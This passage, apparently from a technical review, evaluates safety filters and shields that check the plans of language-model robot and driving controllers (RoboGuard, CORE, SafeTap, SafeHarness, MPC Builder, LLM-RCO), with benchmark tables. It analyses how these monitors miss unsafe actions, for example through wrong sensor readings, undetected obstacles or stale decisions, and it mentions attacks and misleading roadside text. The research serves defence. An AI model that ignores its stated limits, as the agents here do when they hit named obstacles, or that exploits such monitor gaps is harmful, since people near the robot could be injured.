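These figures don't show how often someone would have been hurt, because no robot carries out the requests and the benchmark counts a request as successful once the system accepts it. If the word "violently" has disappeared from the plan, the robot may only make a harmless movement. RoboGuard also had less information than in the original tests, because a model generated each map from a single image. The researchers kept the default rules, added functions for picking up and placing objects, and patched the software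 so that badly formed formulas would not crash it.

Wang and colleagues let the robot act in the household simulator that Kapoor and colleagues used for SafeDec. They tested 300 safe instructions and 300 unsafe ones, and applied five attacks to the unsafe ones. The table gives the average share of unsafe tasks in which the filter never intervened, followed by the share in which the harmful outcome occurred. It includes a version of Llama Guard 3 Vision that received only the instruction's text. Llama Guard 3 Vision is trained to classify content as safe or unsafe.

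| Filter | GPT-4o as planner | DeepSeek-V3.2 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / 47.74% | – / 41.91% |
| RoboGuard | 82.05% / 23.85% | 92.67% / 23.70% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | 40.00% / 20.10% | 40.31% / 17.69% |

The text classifier intervened more often, allowed slightly less harm and took less than a second per task. It offers no formal guarantee, but RoboGuard's guarantee brought no visible benefit in this comparison, presumably because the generated formulas seldom covered the dangerous action.

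With DeepSeek, RoboGuard intervened in about 7% of the unsafe tasks, yet harmful outcomes fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning, but replanning begins only after the filter rejects a plan, and that rejection should count as an intervention. Unless they recorded some interventions incorrectly, blocking plans can account for at most 7 of the 18 points. The rest might come from chance or from some other difference in how the protected robot ran.

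RoboGuard at least blocked only 3.34% of the safe instructions with DeepSeek. A filter that blocks more harm can be useless in practice if it also blocks most safe tasks. RoboSafe, another filter in the comparison, missed only 7.24% of the unsafe tasks with GPT-4o but blocked 91% of the safe ones.

RoboGuard missed 82% of the unsafe tasks even with GPT-4o, the planner from the original experiments, so the planner's age can't be the main reason for the weaker results. The change of tasks is a more likely reason. The Jackal mostly drives to places and looks at things, so a formula can often prevent harm by forbidding a destination. The simulated household robot has 17 actions, and its unsafe tasks include fires, electric shocks and poisoning, where the danger often comes from combining ordinary objects. *When the World Is the Test Suite* observes that defences for robots tend to be specific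 to the attacks they were built for. An engineer who wants to use RoboGuard on a different robot should treat the 2.3% as a result for one navigation robot and run new tests with the new robot's functions, rules and maps.

### Taking the rules from the camera

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* acknowledges that RoboGuard needs an accurate, current map and that temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on continuous motion. Members of the same group address both limitations in a later system, CORE, described in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026). CORE does not need a map in advance. A vision-language model lists safe and unsafe areas from the camera image, using a small vocabulary. For example, it might list ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe.

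Other software finds these areas in the image and projects them onto a grid of the floor. For each square of the grid, it counts how many measured points belonged to safe and unsafe areas. The estimated probability that the square is safe is

number of safe points / (number of safe points + number of unsafe points).

If a square has 18 safe points and two unsafe ones, the estimate is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.95, the robot would have to stay out of the square.

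CORE then changes the robot's motion commands as little as possible to keep it within the permitted squares. The method is a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach a boundary. If h is the robot's distance from the boundary, the rule is

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is a function that increases with h and is zero at the boundary. If α(h) is half of h per second, a robot that is 2 metres away may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and one that is 20 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second. At the boundary it may not move any closer. This gives the designer control over speed, which RoboGuard's formulas about goto can't provide.

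In the tests by Ravichandran and colleagues, CORE prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that could not reason about the scene. Its guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how reliably the camera and the model detect unsafe areas. It also assumes that they detect an area before the robot enters it. If the model recognises a wet floor sign only when the robot is beside it, the rule comes too late to keep the robot off the wet floor.

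The method also relies on the robot being able to stop. CORE's calculations treat a command of zero as always acceptable while the robot is in a safe area. This is true of a machine that stands still when it receives no speed command, but a version for cars would have to include stopping distance in its definition of a safe area.

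## Enforcing limits outside the model: a legged-robot shield and SafeHarness

A four-legged robot may fall if software simply cancels its next command mid-gallop, so a safety filter has to supply another action within a few hundredths of a second. In *SafeTap*, a paper for the KR 2026 conference, Rodríguez and Sánchez describe a shield that does this, which they compute from formal rules before the robot starts.

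SafeHarness, published in September 2026, checks the movements of a robot arm instead. Its experiments also include an agent whose only safety limit is a sentence in the prompt.

### A command in 17 bits

Language models are poor at setting joint angles, so *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe a robot's gait as a grid of zeros and ones. Each row represents a foot, each column a fiftieth of a second, and a 1 means the foot is on the ground. A separately trained controller turned the grid into positions for the robot's 12 joints, and the system worked on a physical robot.

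Rodríguez and Sánchez encode each command as a bitvector, a fixed-length row of bits. Theirs has 17 bits, which allows 131,072 possible commands. In one of their examples, a user says "Gallop forward quickly" while the robot is on slippery ground, and the shield changes the gait to a trot. The table uses invented bits to show how this correction could look.

| Part of the command | Bits | Proposed | Corrected |
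|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground now | 4 | 1000 | 1001 |
| Feet on the ground next | 4 | 0100 | 0110 |
| Gait (walk, trot, pace or gallop) | 2 | 11 (gallop) | 01 (trot) |
| Speed level, from 0 to 15 | 4 | 1100 (12) | 0011 (3) |
| Turn, crouch and jump | 3 | 000 | 000 |

A second bitvector, with 20 bits, contains the sensor readings. They cover the type of terrain, the slope, the distance to an obstacle, the wind, the battery level and whether something has just disturbed the robot. The rules compare parts of the two bitvectors:

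- On slippery terrain, the speed level is at most 3: G (terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)
- On a slope above level 8, the robot does not gallop: G (slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)
- With the battery below level 2, the robot does not jump: G (battery < 2 → jump = 0)

The proposed command breaks the first of these rules and another rule against galloping on slippery terrain. The shield therefore lowers the speed and changes the gait to a trot, and a language model explains the correction to the user. The foot pattern must also change, because a trotting robot moves diagonal pairs of feet together. The designer needs a rule that links each gait to its foot patterns, or the shield could output a gallop's foot pattern labeled "trot".

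The choice of bits also limits which rules are possible. The obstacle reading gives the distance but no direction, so a rule can slow the robot near an obstacle but can't determine which way it should turn.

### Computing the shield in advance

Checking each command on its own is not enough if a rule depends on earlier steps or if two rules can conflict. The software that computes the shield therefore treats the problem as a game between the shield and the environment. At each step, the environment can produce any sensor readings that the designer considers possible, and the shield chooses a command. The software looks for the winning region, the set of situations from which the shield can keep every rule forever, whichever of those readings come next.

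Numbers make this game very large. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) shrinks it by replacing each comparison, such as "the speed is at most 3", with a true-or-false variable. An extra formula records which combinations are possible, since a speed can't be both at most 3 and above 10. A standard program solves the smaller game, and the shield converts the solution back into numbers as it runs.

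A system that reads one number and outputs another illustrates the result. If a reading is below 10, the next output must be above 9. If a reading is 10 or more, the current output must not exceed that reading.

| Step | Reading | Proposed output | Permitted outputs | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 6 | 15 or less | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 15 or less | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | any | 13 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 10 or more | 16 |
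| 5 | 10 | 11 | only 10 | 10 |

At step 5, the output must be at least 10 because of the previous reading and at most 10 because of the current one. If the second rule instead required the output to be lower than the current reading, step 5 would have no valid output, and the software would report that no shield can enforce both rules. A similar conflict could arise on the legged robot if one rule required fast steps after a push and another required slow steps on ice. The designer would learn of the conflict before the robot ran, whereas SafeDec's mask could run out of permitted actions while the robot was moving.

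The finished shield is a Mealy machine, a finite automaton that produces an output at every step. It uses its current state and the sensor readings to check the proposed command, and passes the command on unchanged if it is safe. Otherwise, it calculates a replacement. A replacement that satisfies the rules could still be far from what the user wanted, so Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues also describe how to add an objective, such as choosing the permitted speed closest to the proposed one.

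### Results on four simulated robots

Rodríguez and Sánchez tested the shield on four simulated robots, ranging from a light indoor model to one for rough terrain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated instructions into commands. The instructions came from a person or from the same model acting as a planner. Each robot ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps (20 seconds) each, in which the terrain, slope and obstacles kept changing.

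| Source of the instructions | Violations without the shield | Violations with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

The zeros show that the software worked as designed, but they are weaker evidence that the robot would stay upright, because a correctly computed shield prevents every violation of its own rules when the simulator supplies exact readings. In a separate test with vague commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", the researchers counted between 17 and 36 instability events per robot without the shield, but they don't report a comparable count with it.

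*SafeTap* reports no rate of task success, so the shield's effect on usefulness is uncertain. The closest measure is the average speed level, which in the test with vague commands fell 35%, from 10.95 without the shield to 7.08 with it. A delivery robot that moves a third more slowly may still arrive, but it could run out of time or battery.

If the shield's reported intervention rate of about 7% refers to control steps, it can't explain this drop. Even cutting the speed from 15 to 0 in 7% of the steps would have lowered the average by only about one level. The rate may count something else, or the shielded robot may have received slower commands to begin with.

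The shield took an average of 0.095 milliseconds per step, which is negligible when the robot needs a command every 20 milliseconds. The language model averaged 3.58 milliseconds per step, which is surprisingly low, since models in the Talk2Drive tests took seconds to process a spoken request. Over 1,000 steps, that adds up to 3.6 seconds, or about one or two calls to a large model, so the model may have issued only a few commands per scenario. A shield can work well with such a slow model because it can check the latest command against new sensor readings at every step while the model prepares the next one.

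### Three ways to control a robot arm

A robot arm on a table can usually stop without falling over, so a filter can reject a movement and wait for a better one. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to coding agents, which are language models that control a robot by writing and running code. The agent has to complete a task without touching an obstacle, and the prompt states this rule explicitly. The paper compares three settings.

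In the first setting, the model works alone. It directs the arm's movements without any stored skills, tools or memory.

The second setting adds ready-made skills, using the system from *Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The agent can only choose from a fixed list of calls, such as MOVE_TO, ROTATE_WRIST and SET_GRIPPER. The call VLA_ACT hands control to a vision-language-action model for delicate contact, such as grasping a carton. When the agent completes a practice task, it saves the successful sequence of calls, replacing the objects' coordinates with descriptions of the objects. In a later task, it finds the objects in the new scene and repeats the sequence.

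The third setting is SafeHarness, which adds a planning procedure that the agent can't skip:

1. An image-segmentation model marks the target and the obstacle with boxes.
2. The language model proposes a route for the arm as a series of points.
3. Separate software rejects the route if the gripper, or an object in it, would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The language model then has to propose another route.
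4. The arm follows the approved route, and the software repeats the check before each movement. If the gripper gets stuck more than 3 centimetres from the next point, the model plans a new route from there.
5. Before the gripper picks up or releases an object, the software tests whether it would come within 2 centimetres of the obstacle. If so, the gripper approaches from the side farthest from the obstacle. If no side is clear, it turns so that it opens alongside the obstacle and lowers the object vertically.

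The agent plans a new route after picking up an object, because a carton in the gripper needs more space than the gripper alone. In one demonstration, the task was to put orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. The agent with skills mentioned the bottle in its reasoning, then moved the arm straight through it. With SafeHarness, the arm went around the bottle to reach the juice. It then took a direct route to the basket, because the bottle was no longer in the way.

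### Results by level and model

The test scenes come from SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) created in *VLSA* by adding household objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks. Each task has two levels. At Level I, the obstacle is near the target object, and at Level II, it blocks the arm's usual path for carrying the object. Xu's team ran each of the 32 scenes ten times with every combination of model and setting.

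They report three measures:

- Task success is the percentage of episodes in which the robot achieves the goal, whether or not it hits the obstacle.
- Collision avoidance is the percentage in which the obstacle never moves by more than a millimetre, whether or not the robot achieves the goal.
- Safe success is the percentage in which the robot achieves the goal and the obstacle stays in place.

The table gives the three percentages in that order.

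| Model and setting | Level I | Level II | All 32 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 43.1 / 43.1 / 25.6 | 19.4 / 56.9 / 18.8 | 31.3 / 50.0 / 22.2 |
| GPT-5.5 with skills | 44.4 / 18.1 / 13.1 | 68.1 / 69.4 / 49.4 | 56.2 / 43.8 / 31.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with SafeHarness | 86.2 / 90.0 / 80.0 | 71.2 / 83.8 / 66.3 | 78.8 / 86.9 / 73.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 36.9 / 50.6 / 30.6 | 31.9 / 74.4 / 31.3 | 34.4 / 62.5 / 30.9 |
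| GPT-6 Astra with skills | 56.9 / 19.4 / 11.9 | 43.1 / 49.4 / 25.6 | 50.0 / 34.4 / 18.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra with SafeHarness | 90.0 / 92.5 / 83.8 | 72.5 / 91.2 / 72.5 | 81.2 / 91.9 / 78.1 |

Skills raised overall task success with both models. But at Level I, they cut collision avoidance by more than half, and safe success fell from 25.6% to 13.1% with GPT-5.5 and from 30.6% to 11.9% with Astra.

Xu and colleagues explain that the agent had learned its skills in scenes without obstacles. When a skill matched the task, the agent repeated it instead of working out how to avoid the obstacle. Few skills covered carrying an object across the table, so at Level II the agent more often had to plan for itself. This explanation fits GPT-5.5, whose safe success at Level II rose from 18.8% to 49.4% with skills, but it fits Astra less well, because Astra's safe success fell at that level too.

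Early failures make the arm without skills look safer, a problem the VICS experiments also had, so the share of successful episodes without collisions is a more informative measure. Adding skills reduced this share from 71% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from 90% to 38% for Astra. Some of the reduction may occur because a model without skills succeeds mainly in scenes where the obstacle is easy to avoid.

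The results also show that limiting a model to high-level actions does not by itself ensure safety. MOVE_TO is a permitted call, but it accepts a destination on the far side of a wine bottle, and the straight line there passes through the bottle.

### Whether a stronger model solves the problem

With skills, the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 60 of 320 episodes safely, compared with 100 for GPT-5.5. This was the lowest safe success of all six combinations. One pair of models can't establish a general trend, although a larger comparison suggests a similar pattern.

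In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models planning tasks that contained a danger. Among 18 open models, the share of tasks with a workable plan ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose steeply with model size. The share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, ranged only from 38% to 57%. The rate of safe, workable plans was close to the product of the two shares, so a model that found workable plans for 90% of tasks and avoided the danger in half would produce a safe, workable plan for about 45%. Larger models were safer overall mainly because more of their plans worked.

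Three commercial reasoning models did better, avoiding the danger in 71% to 81% of tasks, so improving the models can help. Even with the best of them, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, almost one in five working plans was dangerous. The benchmark shows that planning ability and caution can develop separately. It doesn't explain why Astra ignored an explicit instruction, because the models in the benchmark had to infer the danger from a description of the scene, whereas Xu's prompts stated what the robot must not touch.

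### A limit in the prompt and a limit in software

In the transcripts, the agents with skills identified the obstacle and repeated the instruction not to touch it, but still hit it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the length of the conversation partly explains the collisions. The instruction appears near the beginning, and the model receives tens of thousands more tokens of images and results before the arm approaches the obstacle. SafeHarness stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks every route against it.

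The collisions may also occur because the model retains the instruction but lacks a good method for finding a clear route. Repeating the instruction just before each movement would help distinguish the two explanations. If collisions continued, losing the instruction could not be the main cause.

In *SafeTap*'s longer runs, the planner received an explanation whenever the shield corrected a command. These explanations reduced repeated unsafe proposals from an average of 42 to 17 per robot, but the shield still had to block the rest.

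SafeHarness blocks movements and also provides measured positions and a procedure for finding another route. Xu's team tested the route check and the contact procedure separately. The table shows safe success across all 32 scenes.

| Setting | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Skills only | 31.3% | 18.8% |
| Skills and contact procedure | 41.3% | 39.4% |
| Skills and route check | 60.6% | 64.4% |
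| Skills and both (SafeHarness) | 73.1% | 78.1% |

The route check contributed more. Even when the obstacle is next to the target, the arm can knock it over while lifting a tall object such as a wine bottle, and the lift is already part of the next route.

A filter that only adjusts each command has more difficulty getting around an obstacle. Hu and colleagues' AEGIS adds a control barrier function, the method that CORE uses, to a vision-language-action model. It increased collision avoidance from 17.1% to 68.9% and average task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. But success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, and the arm may not recover from them.

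SafeHarness with Astra scored higher than AEGIS on both averages, but the comparison of task success is not entirely fair. Hu and colleagues stopped most episodes after 300 steps, while SafeHarness was allowed up to 900 and typically took about 400 to succeed.

Xu's team also used SafeHarness on a physical arm, with two obstacles in each scene and 40 trials in total. GPT-5.5 completed 26 tasks with SafeHarness and 11 without it. The number of trials with a collision fell from 22 to 7. The researchers don't report how many tasks GPT-5.5 completed without a collision.

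### Wrong sensors and wrong rules

RoboGuard checks a whole plan in advance but doesn't check the robot's later movements. The legged-robot shield and SafeHarness keep checking while the robot moves, but they depend on measurements and on limits that someone has chosen.

| | Legged-robot shield | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|
| What it must sense | Terrain, slope, obstacle distance, wind, battery level and disturbances | Positions of the target, the obstacle, the gripper and any held object |
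| What someone must specify | Limits for each situation, and how quickly conditions can change | Which object to avoid, and how far away to stay |
| Response to a forbidden proposal | Replaces the command in the same step | Rejects the route and asks the model for another |
| Formal guarantee | Yes, if the readings and assumptions are correct | No |

If the legged robot's camera mistakes ice for flat ground, the rules for slippery terrain don't apply and the shield allows a gallop. If it mistakes a dry floor for ice, the robot slows down unnecessarily. A reading that switches back and forth could be worse, because the shield might change the gait every 20 milliseconds, while one cycle of leg movements in SayTap takes about half a second. The designer could add a rule limiting how often the gait changes.

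Even a correct reading can arrive too late, as with CORE's wet floor sign. The speed rule limits the robot's commanded speed rather than its actual speed, so a safer rule would slow the robot before it reached the ice, which would require a sensor that can detect ice ahead.

The shield's guarantee also depends on assumptions about the surroundings. In one example, Rodríguez and Sánchez assume that the slope reading changes by at most two levels per step. At a kerb or staircase the reading could change by more, and the proof would no longer apply.

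SafeHarness's 12-centimetre margin can absorb small measurement errors, but it doesn't help if the segmentation model fails to detect an obstacle, such as a glass vase, because there is then no box to check the route against. In two-part tasks, SafeHarness reuses the obstacle's position from the first part. If someone has moved a bottle in the meantime, the new route may avoid the bottle's old position and hit it in its new one. The arm replans when it gets stuck, but by then it may already have knocked the bottle over.

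AEGIS shows how much such errors can matter. Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system identifies and measures the obstacle correctly. In their simulations, 31% of episodes still included a collision. They attribute the collisions mainly to the system choosing the wrong object, misjudging its location or underestimating its size. AEGIS protects only the gripper, so other parts of the arm can still hit things. SafeHarness's route check has the same gap, since it covers only the gripper and what it holds.

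The limits may also be unsuitable. On a crowded kitchen counter, a 12-centimetre margin could leave no gap between objects wide enough for the arm, which would then have to pass above them or leave the task unfinished.

Some dangers have little to do with the distance to an obstacle. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' planning benchmark, a person asks a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The safe plan is to put the knife in a drawer. SafeHarness's distance checks would also allow the robot to leave the knife on the table, within the child's reach, as long as the arm touched nothing on the way.

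## Language models that choose manoeuvres for a conventional driving controller

A robot arm can wait while a language model works out another route, but a car on a motorway keeps moving. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it travels 30 metres if the model takes one second to respond. A conventional controller that recalculates steering and braking every 10 milliseconds can adjust them every 0.3 metres.

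| Event | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of a fast controller | 0.01 s | 0.3 m |
| A one-second reply from a language model | 1 s | 30 m |
| Slowest command with GPT-5.2 in Talk2Drive | 4.5 s | 136 m |
| Slowest command with Gemini 3 Flash Preview in Talk2Drive | 105 s | 3.2 km |

The Talk2Drive times come from Feakins and colleagues and include speech recognition. Designers have to plan for the slowest reply, because braking late even once can cause a crash.

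Speed may become a weaker reason for keeping language models away from the steering, since Alpamayo-R1 can already generate a trajectory within one 10-millisecond control cycle, not counting the rest of its processing. But according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), vision-language models also lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own, besides being too slow for real-time control. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate.

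### Turning a manoeuvre into steering and acceleration

*LVLM-MPC Collaboration for Autonomous Driving* (Atsuta, Honda and colleagues, 2025) presents a design from Nagoya University in which a vision-language model can give only three commands: LANE_LEFT, IDLE and LANE_RIGHT. The model receives an overhead picture of the traffic and a text prompt. Other software decides how to carry out each command, and keeps following the last one while the model prepares the next.

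That software uses model predictive control. At every cycle, it looks for the best sequence of accelerations and steering angles over a short period, carries out the first step, then measures the car's new state and calculates again. The Nagoya controller plans 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, or one second in total. It looks for the controls u that minimise

J = J₀(x₀, u₀) + J₁(x₁, u₁) + … ,

where x is the predicted state of the traffic and J is a cost. Three conditions apply:

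- Each predicted state follows from the previous one under the dynamics model: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ, uₖ) · 0.05.
- Every limit holds: g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0.
- Any quantity that must have an exact value has it: h(xₖ, uₖ) = 0.

A lane change has a cost that grows with the square of the car's distance from the centre of the new lane. It also grows with the steering angle and with how fast that angle changes, so the cheapest plan is a smooth one. One of the limits is

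(minimum gap) − (distance to the other vehicle) ≤ 0.

If the minimum gap is 15 metres, a car 20 metres away gives a value of −5, which meets the limit. A car 12 metres away gives 3, which breaks it.

The software, MPC Builder, assembles each problem from six reusable parts because writing a separate controller for every combination of task and traffic would take a lot of work.

| Part | What it adds to the problem | When the software uses it |
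|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Equations for the car's own motion | Always |
| Lane keeping | A cost for drifting or steering sharply, and steering limits | After IDLE |
| Lane change | A cost for distance from the new lane, and a minimum gap | After LANE_LEFT or LANE_RIGHT |
| Constant speed | A cost for departing from the set speed | When the vehicle ahead is far away |
| Adaptive cruise control | A cost for departing from the following distance, and a minimum gap | When the vehicle ahead is within twice the following distance |
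| Nearby vehicle | A minimum distance from one vehicle, which it assumes will hold its speed | Once for each of up to six vehicles |

A simple rule chooses between constant speed and adaptive cruise control, so the language model has no control over speed. If a passenger is in a hurry, the model can only look for a faster lane.

### Switching between tasks

The model may output LANE_LEFT while a car in the left lane is too close. Before switching, MPC Builder tests the controls it calculated in the previous cycle against the limits of the new task. If they meet every limit, it switches immediately. These controls usually keep the car in its present lane, so for a lane change the test mainly shows whether the gap is large enough over the next second. The test can fail even when another sequence of controls would work, and Atsuta's team describes it as practical rather than strict.

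A controller that simply refused the lane change could end up in a deadlock, with the model repeating a request that never becomes possible. MPC Builder instead solves an intermediate problem. It keeps the limits of the old task, combines the costs of both tasks, and adds a penalty for breaking the limits of the new one. The penalty for a gap that is too small is

ρ · max(0, minimum gap − actual gap)².

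If ρ is 1 and the minimum is 15 metres, a 12-metre gap adds a penalty of 9 and a 14-metre gap adds a penalty of 1. The car can therefore reduce the penalty by speeding up or slowing down until the gap is large enough. If the new task still fails the test after 50 consecutive cycles (2.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per cycle), the software rejects the command, returns to the old task and notifies the model of the rejection.

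Atsuta and colleagues say that returning to the old task is guaranteed to be feasible because that task's limits applied throughout. However, the solver in their experiments can't enforce hard limits. It samples many sequences of controls and adds a penalty of 100 wherever one breaks a limit. It could still favour a sequence that breaks a limit if doing so lowered the rest of the objective by more than 100, or if every sequence it sampled broke one.

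### Tests on a simulated motorway

The researchers used GPT-4o and ran 30 episodes of 50 seconds each on a busy three-lane motorway in the simulator HighwayEnv. Their prompt included "I'm in a hurry", to encourage lane changes, and an instruction to keep a safe distance. They compared the full system with two simpler ones. The first used a PID controller that followed the model's commands without planning around other vehicles, and the model could also choose FASTER and SLOWER. The second used model predictive control but had no intermediate problem and gave the model no feedback.

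The table shows the episodes without a collision, followed by the share of lane changes that kept the required gap.

| System | With the safety instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and PID controller | 4 of 30 / 91.3% | 1 of 30 / 76.3% |
| Model and predictive control | 30 of 30 / 94.8% | 28 of 30 / 74.0% |
| Full system | 30 of 30 / 100% | 30 of 30 / 100% |

Predictive control accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. With the PID controller, the car often hit the vehicle ahead, even though the prompt told the model to keep its distance. The intermediate problem and the feedback mainly improved the gaps between cars. Without them, one lane change left so little room that the car behind had to slow down.

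The safety instruction reduced how often MPC Builder intervened in the model's lane changes. With the instruction, the software assisted seven of 133 lane changes and rejected two, or 7% in total. Without it, the software assisted 52 of 158 and rejected ten, or 39%. Such an instruction is worth keeping because it reduces the number of bad proposals, but the controller still has to handle those that remain.

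The intermediate problem also made the system more useful. When the researchers removed it, rejections rose from two to 17 and the car covered less distance on average.

These results leave considerable uncertainty about how the system would perform on real roads. It had no collisions in 30 episodes, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 10% per episode at 95% confidence. The 100% rate of safe lane changes mostly reflects a limit that the software enforces, as with the legged-robot shield. The researchers also paused the simulation while GPT-4o prepared each reply, so its decisions were never out of date.

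### Driving when part of the image is missing

The Nagoya controller needs to know where the other vehicles are. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, address what a car should do when a camera fault or an attack hides part of the scene. The usual response is to stop, which can block traffic. Their system, LLM-RCO, takes control from the normal driving software and tries to continue cautiously:

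1. A multimodal language model examines recent images and guesses what the missing area hides and how it is moving, for example a bicycle coming the other way.
2. It chooses between moving on and stopping to observe.
3. A language model writes a short plan made of condition-action pairs. One pair might be "no immediate hazard to the left, in front or to the right" with "move forward, decelerate".
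4. Before each action, a rule-based verifier tests whether its condition still holds. If not, the model has to write a new plan.
5. Ordinary code converts the action into throttle and brake values, and a PID controller calculates the steering.

The model chooses manoeuvres here too, but the code converts them into pedal positions without predicting where the car will go. "Constant speed", for example, always sets the throttle to 0.7 of its maximum, so a slow-moving car would accelerate.

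A language model also sets limits for the current weather and traffic. In one example, it allows 40 km/h and a maximum deceleration of 3 metres per second squared. If the car exceeds a limit, the code adjusts the pedals or the steering. The deceleration limit makes ordinary driving smoother, but it could make an emergency worse. Under the published formulas, if a car braked at 6 metres per second squared because a child had run into the road, the code would ease the brake. Another formula adds braking if the estimated stopping distance exceeds a set value, but in the example that value is 25 metres, so the formula applies only above about 44 km/h.

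### How the verifier works

The verifier first compares the missing regions across successive images. If their number changes, or if they shift too far against the background, it rejects the planned action. Otherwise, it adds the area of the missing regions to the area of the boxes around any vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians that the software has detected. If the total exceeds 5% of the image, it reports an immediate hazard, which blocks any action that was conditional on there being no immediate hazard.

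Image area is a crude measure of danger. With a 90-degree lens and a 4:3 image, an adult 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide fills 5% of the picture only within about 2.4 metres of the camera, and the back of a typical car only within about 4.2 metres. A car moving at 10 metres per second needs more than 6 metres to stop, even with firm braking. The test reacts earlier on a busy street because it adds up the areas of all the objects, but a single pedestrian on an empty road may not trigger it in time. The area also doesn't depend on whether a pedestrian is stepping into the road or walking away from it.

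Even so, the verifier helped in tests in the driving simulator CARLA. When the researchers hid bicycles from the driving system TransFuser, adding the verifier raised its infraction score from 0.42 to 0.77, where 1 means no collisions or traffic violations. The limits from the language model raised it only to 0.80.

### Results with hidden objects

The main tests used 36 simulated routes averaging 1.5 km, with two driving systems, TransFuser and InterFuser. Software detected traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians or bicycles and blacked them out, and LLM-RCO then took over. The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes multiplied by its infraction score. The table gives the mean of three runs without and with LLM-RCO, using GPT-4o-mini and no time limit.

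| Hidden objects | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 4.9 → 11.0 | 27.4 → 30.7 |
| Stop signs | 2.2 → 2.7 | 21.2 → 21.2 |
| Pedestrians | 0.3 → 1.9 | 15.1 → 20.0 |
| Bicycles | 6.5 → 9.1 | 36.5 → 41.8 |

With nothing hidden, TransFuser scored 13.2 and InterFuser scored 71.3. LLM-RCO therefore recovered part of TransFuser's loss but little of InterFuser's. InterFuser's gains were also no larger than the variation between runs. With hidden pedestrians, for example, its scores typically varied by 6.5 points without LLM-RCO and 4.8 points with it.

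Making little progress can improve the score, as with the early endings in the VICS experiments. In a version of the test with a 30-minute limit, TransFuser with LLM-RCO scored 26.3 when bicycles were hidden, although it completed only 32.5% of its route. TransFuser with full vision completed 97.4% and scored 13.5.

These results are also weak evidence about ordinary camera faults, because blacking out an object is an unusual kind of sensor failure. The black rectangle follows the pedestrian and grows as the pedestrian gets closer, so it still shows roughly where the danger is. Dirt on a lens stays in one place and may hide a pedestrian, an empty pavement or both in turn.

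### Errors that the controller can't correct

A predictive controller can prevent a lane change into an occupied space, but it can't check whether there is a good reason for the lane change. In one Talk2Drive trial, a driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the speech-recognition program produced an empty transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a lane change to the left. If the left lane were clear, the Nagoya controller would make that lane change smoothly and at a safe distance from every other car. It would do the same if misleading text on a roadside sign had prompted the manoeuvre.

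A decision can also become out of date before the car acts on it. Suppose the model chooses LANE_RIGHT to reach an exit 80 metres ahead and takes three seconds to reply. At 30 metres per second, the car will have travelled 90 metres and passed the exit. MPC Builder would use current measurements to check for a car on the right, but it would not check whether there was still a reason to change lanes.

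One remedy is to record when the camera took each image and discard any decision based on one that is too old. A half-second limit would cap the distance travelled at 15 metres, but it would reject nearly every reply from a model that takes a second. Another is to use conditions like LLM-RCO's, which software tests just before each action. These would be more useful for stale decisions if they included the reason for the manoeuvre, such as "the exit is still ahead". Long plans are risky even with conditions. When Hu's team raised the limit on how many steps LLM-RCO could plan ahead, a moderate increase could raise the driving score, but infractions rose sharply at the highest limits.

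MPC Builder, like SafeHarness, does not protect against objects that the sensors miss. If they miss a motorcycle, no distance limit is set for it, and a plan that meets every condition can still go through it. The language model is unlikely to help if its overhead picture comes from the same sensor data. LLM-RCO can guess at a hidden object, but only when other software has established that part of the image is missing.

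The one-second plan also covers less than the car's stopping distance, a problem that SafeDec's single-step check would share on a road. At 30 metres per second, the plan covers 30 metres, but the car needs about 56 to stop. The cruise-control rule therefore has to make the car brake earlier, and whether it does depends on the following distance the designer chose.

### Waymo's trajectory checker

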